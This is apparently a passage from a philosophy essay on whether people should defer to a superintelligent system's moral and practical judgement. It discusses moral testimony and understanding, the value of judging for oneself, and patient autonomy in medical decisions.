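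A person usually gains these abilities through practice, and can't get them just by hearing the right answer. Hills also thinks the abilities matter for how much credit an action deserves. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told her it was right has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks that someone who acts on moral advice can do the right thing for the right reason, just as a patient can have a good reason to take a medicine because her doctor recommends it, even if only the doctor knows how it works. Paulina Sliwa explains the oddity differently. Some of the usual examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. Their ignorance is disturbing, but they do nothing wrong by asking for help.

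Hills accepts that people who judge badly should sometimes do as they are told. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting subtle cases. When women he knows call a man sexist, Peter often can't see why, and Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. If a superintelligence were a reliable moral judge, we might all be in Peter's position on some questions.

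A person who accepts an answer can also still try to understand it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that relying on moral testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would gain any understanding by ignoring reliable testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can itself give people moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. The nurse could ask the superintelligence about harder cases, such as a patient who has said they don't want to know their diagnosis, and keep asking until she could work out new cases alone.

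A better judge is especially hard to recognise on moral questions, because there is no agreed list of answers to check it against. People could test a superintelligence on cases that almost everyone agrees about, but they would mostly want its advice on disputed ones. If it said that most people were badly wrong about some moral question, they might be unable to tell whether it had understood something they had missed or had made a mistake.

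### Being wrong about what matters, and judging for oneself

People who don't want to defer on practical and moral questions may worry that the system is wrong about what matters. For example, it might recommend a drug without allowing for how much the emergency patient fears a bleed. This worry is about accuracy, so it would disappear if the system were right about both what matters and the facts.

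Others object to deferring because they think it is worthwhile for people to judge for themselves, even when they judge worse than the system. This objection applies even to a system that is always right. Someone who enjoys crosswords doesn't want a machine to fill in the answers, and a person might reasonably want to choose her own career or work out her own moral views.

A person deciding whether to defer has to weigh the value of judging for herself against what she loses by doing so. Suppose the right answer is worth 100 units to her and the wrong answer is worth nothing. If she is right 70 per cent of the time and the system is right 95 per cent of the time, she loses 25 units on average by judging alone. If she is choosing a novel, the loss may be only a slightly duller weekend, which she may gladly accept. An emergency doctor deciding whether a patient has a clot would need a much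 better reason to judge alone, because the patient would bear most of the harm.

Accepting a system's judgement also doesn't settle who should make the decision. The patient could believe everything the system predicts, including that she will probably regret refusing the drug, and still have the right to refuse it. Bostrom's principle is about what people should believe, so it doesn't permit the doctor to treat her anyway.
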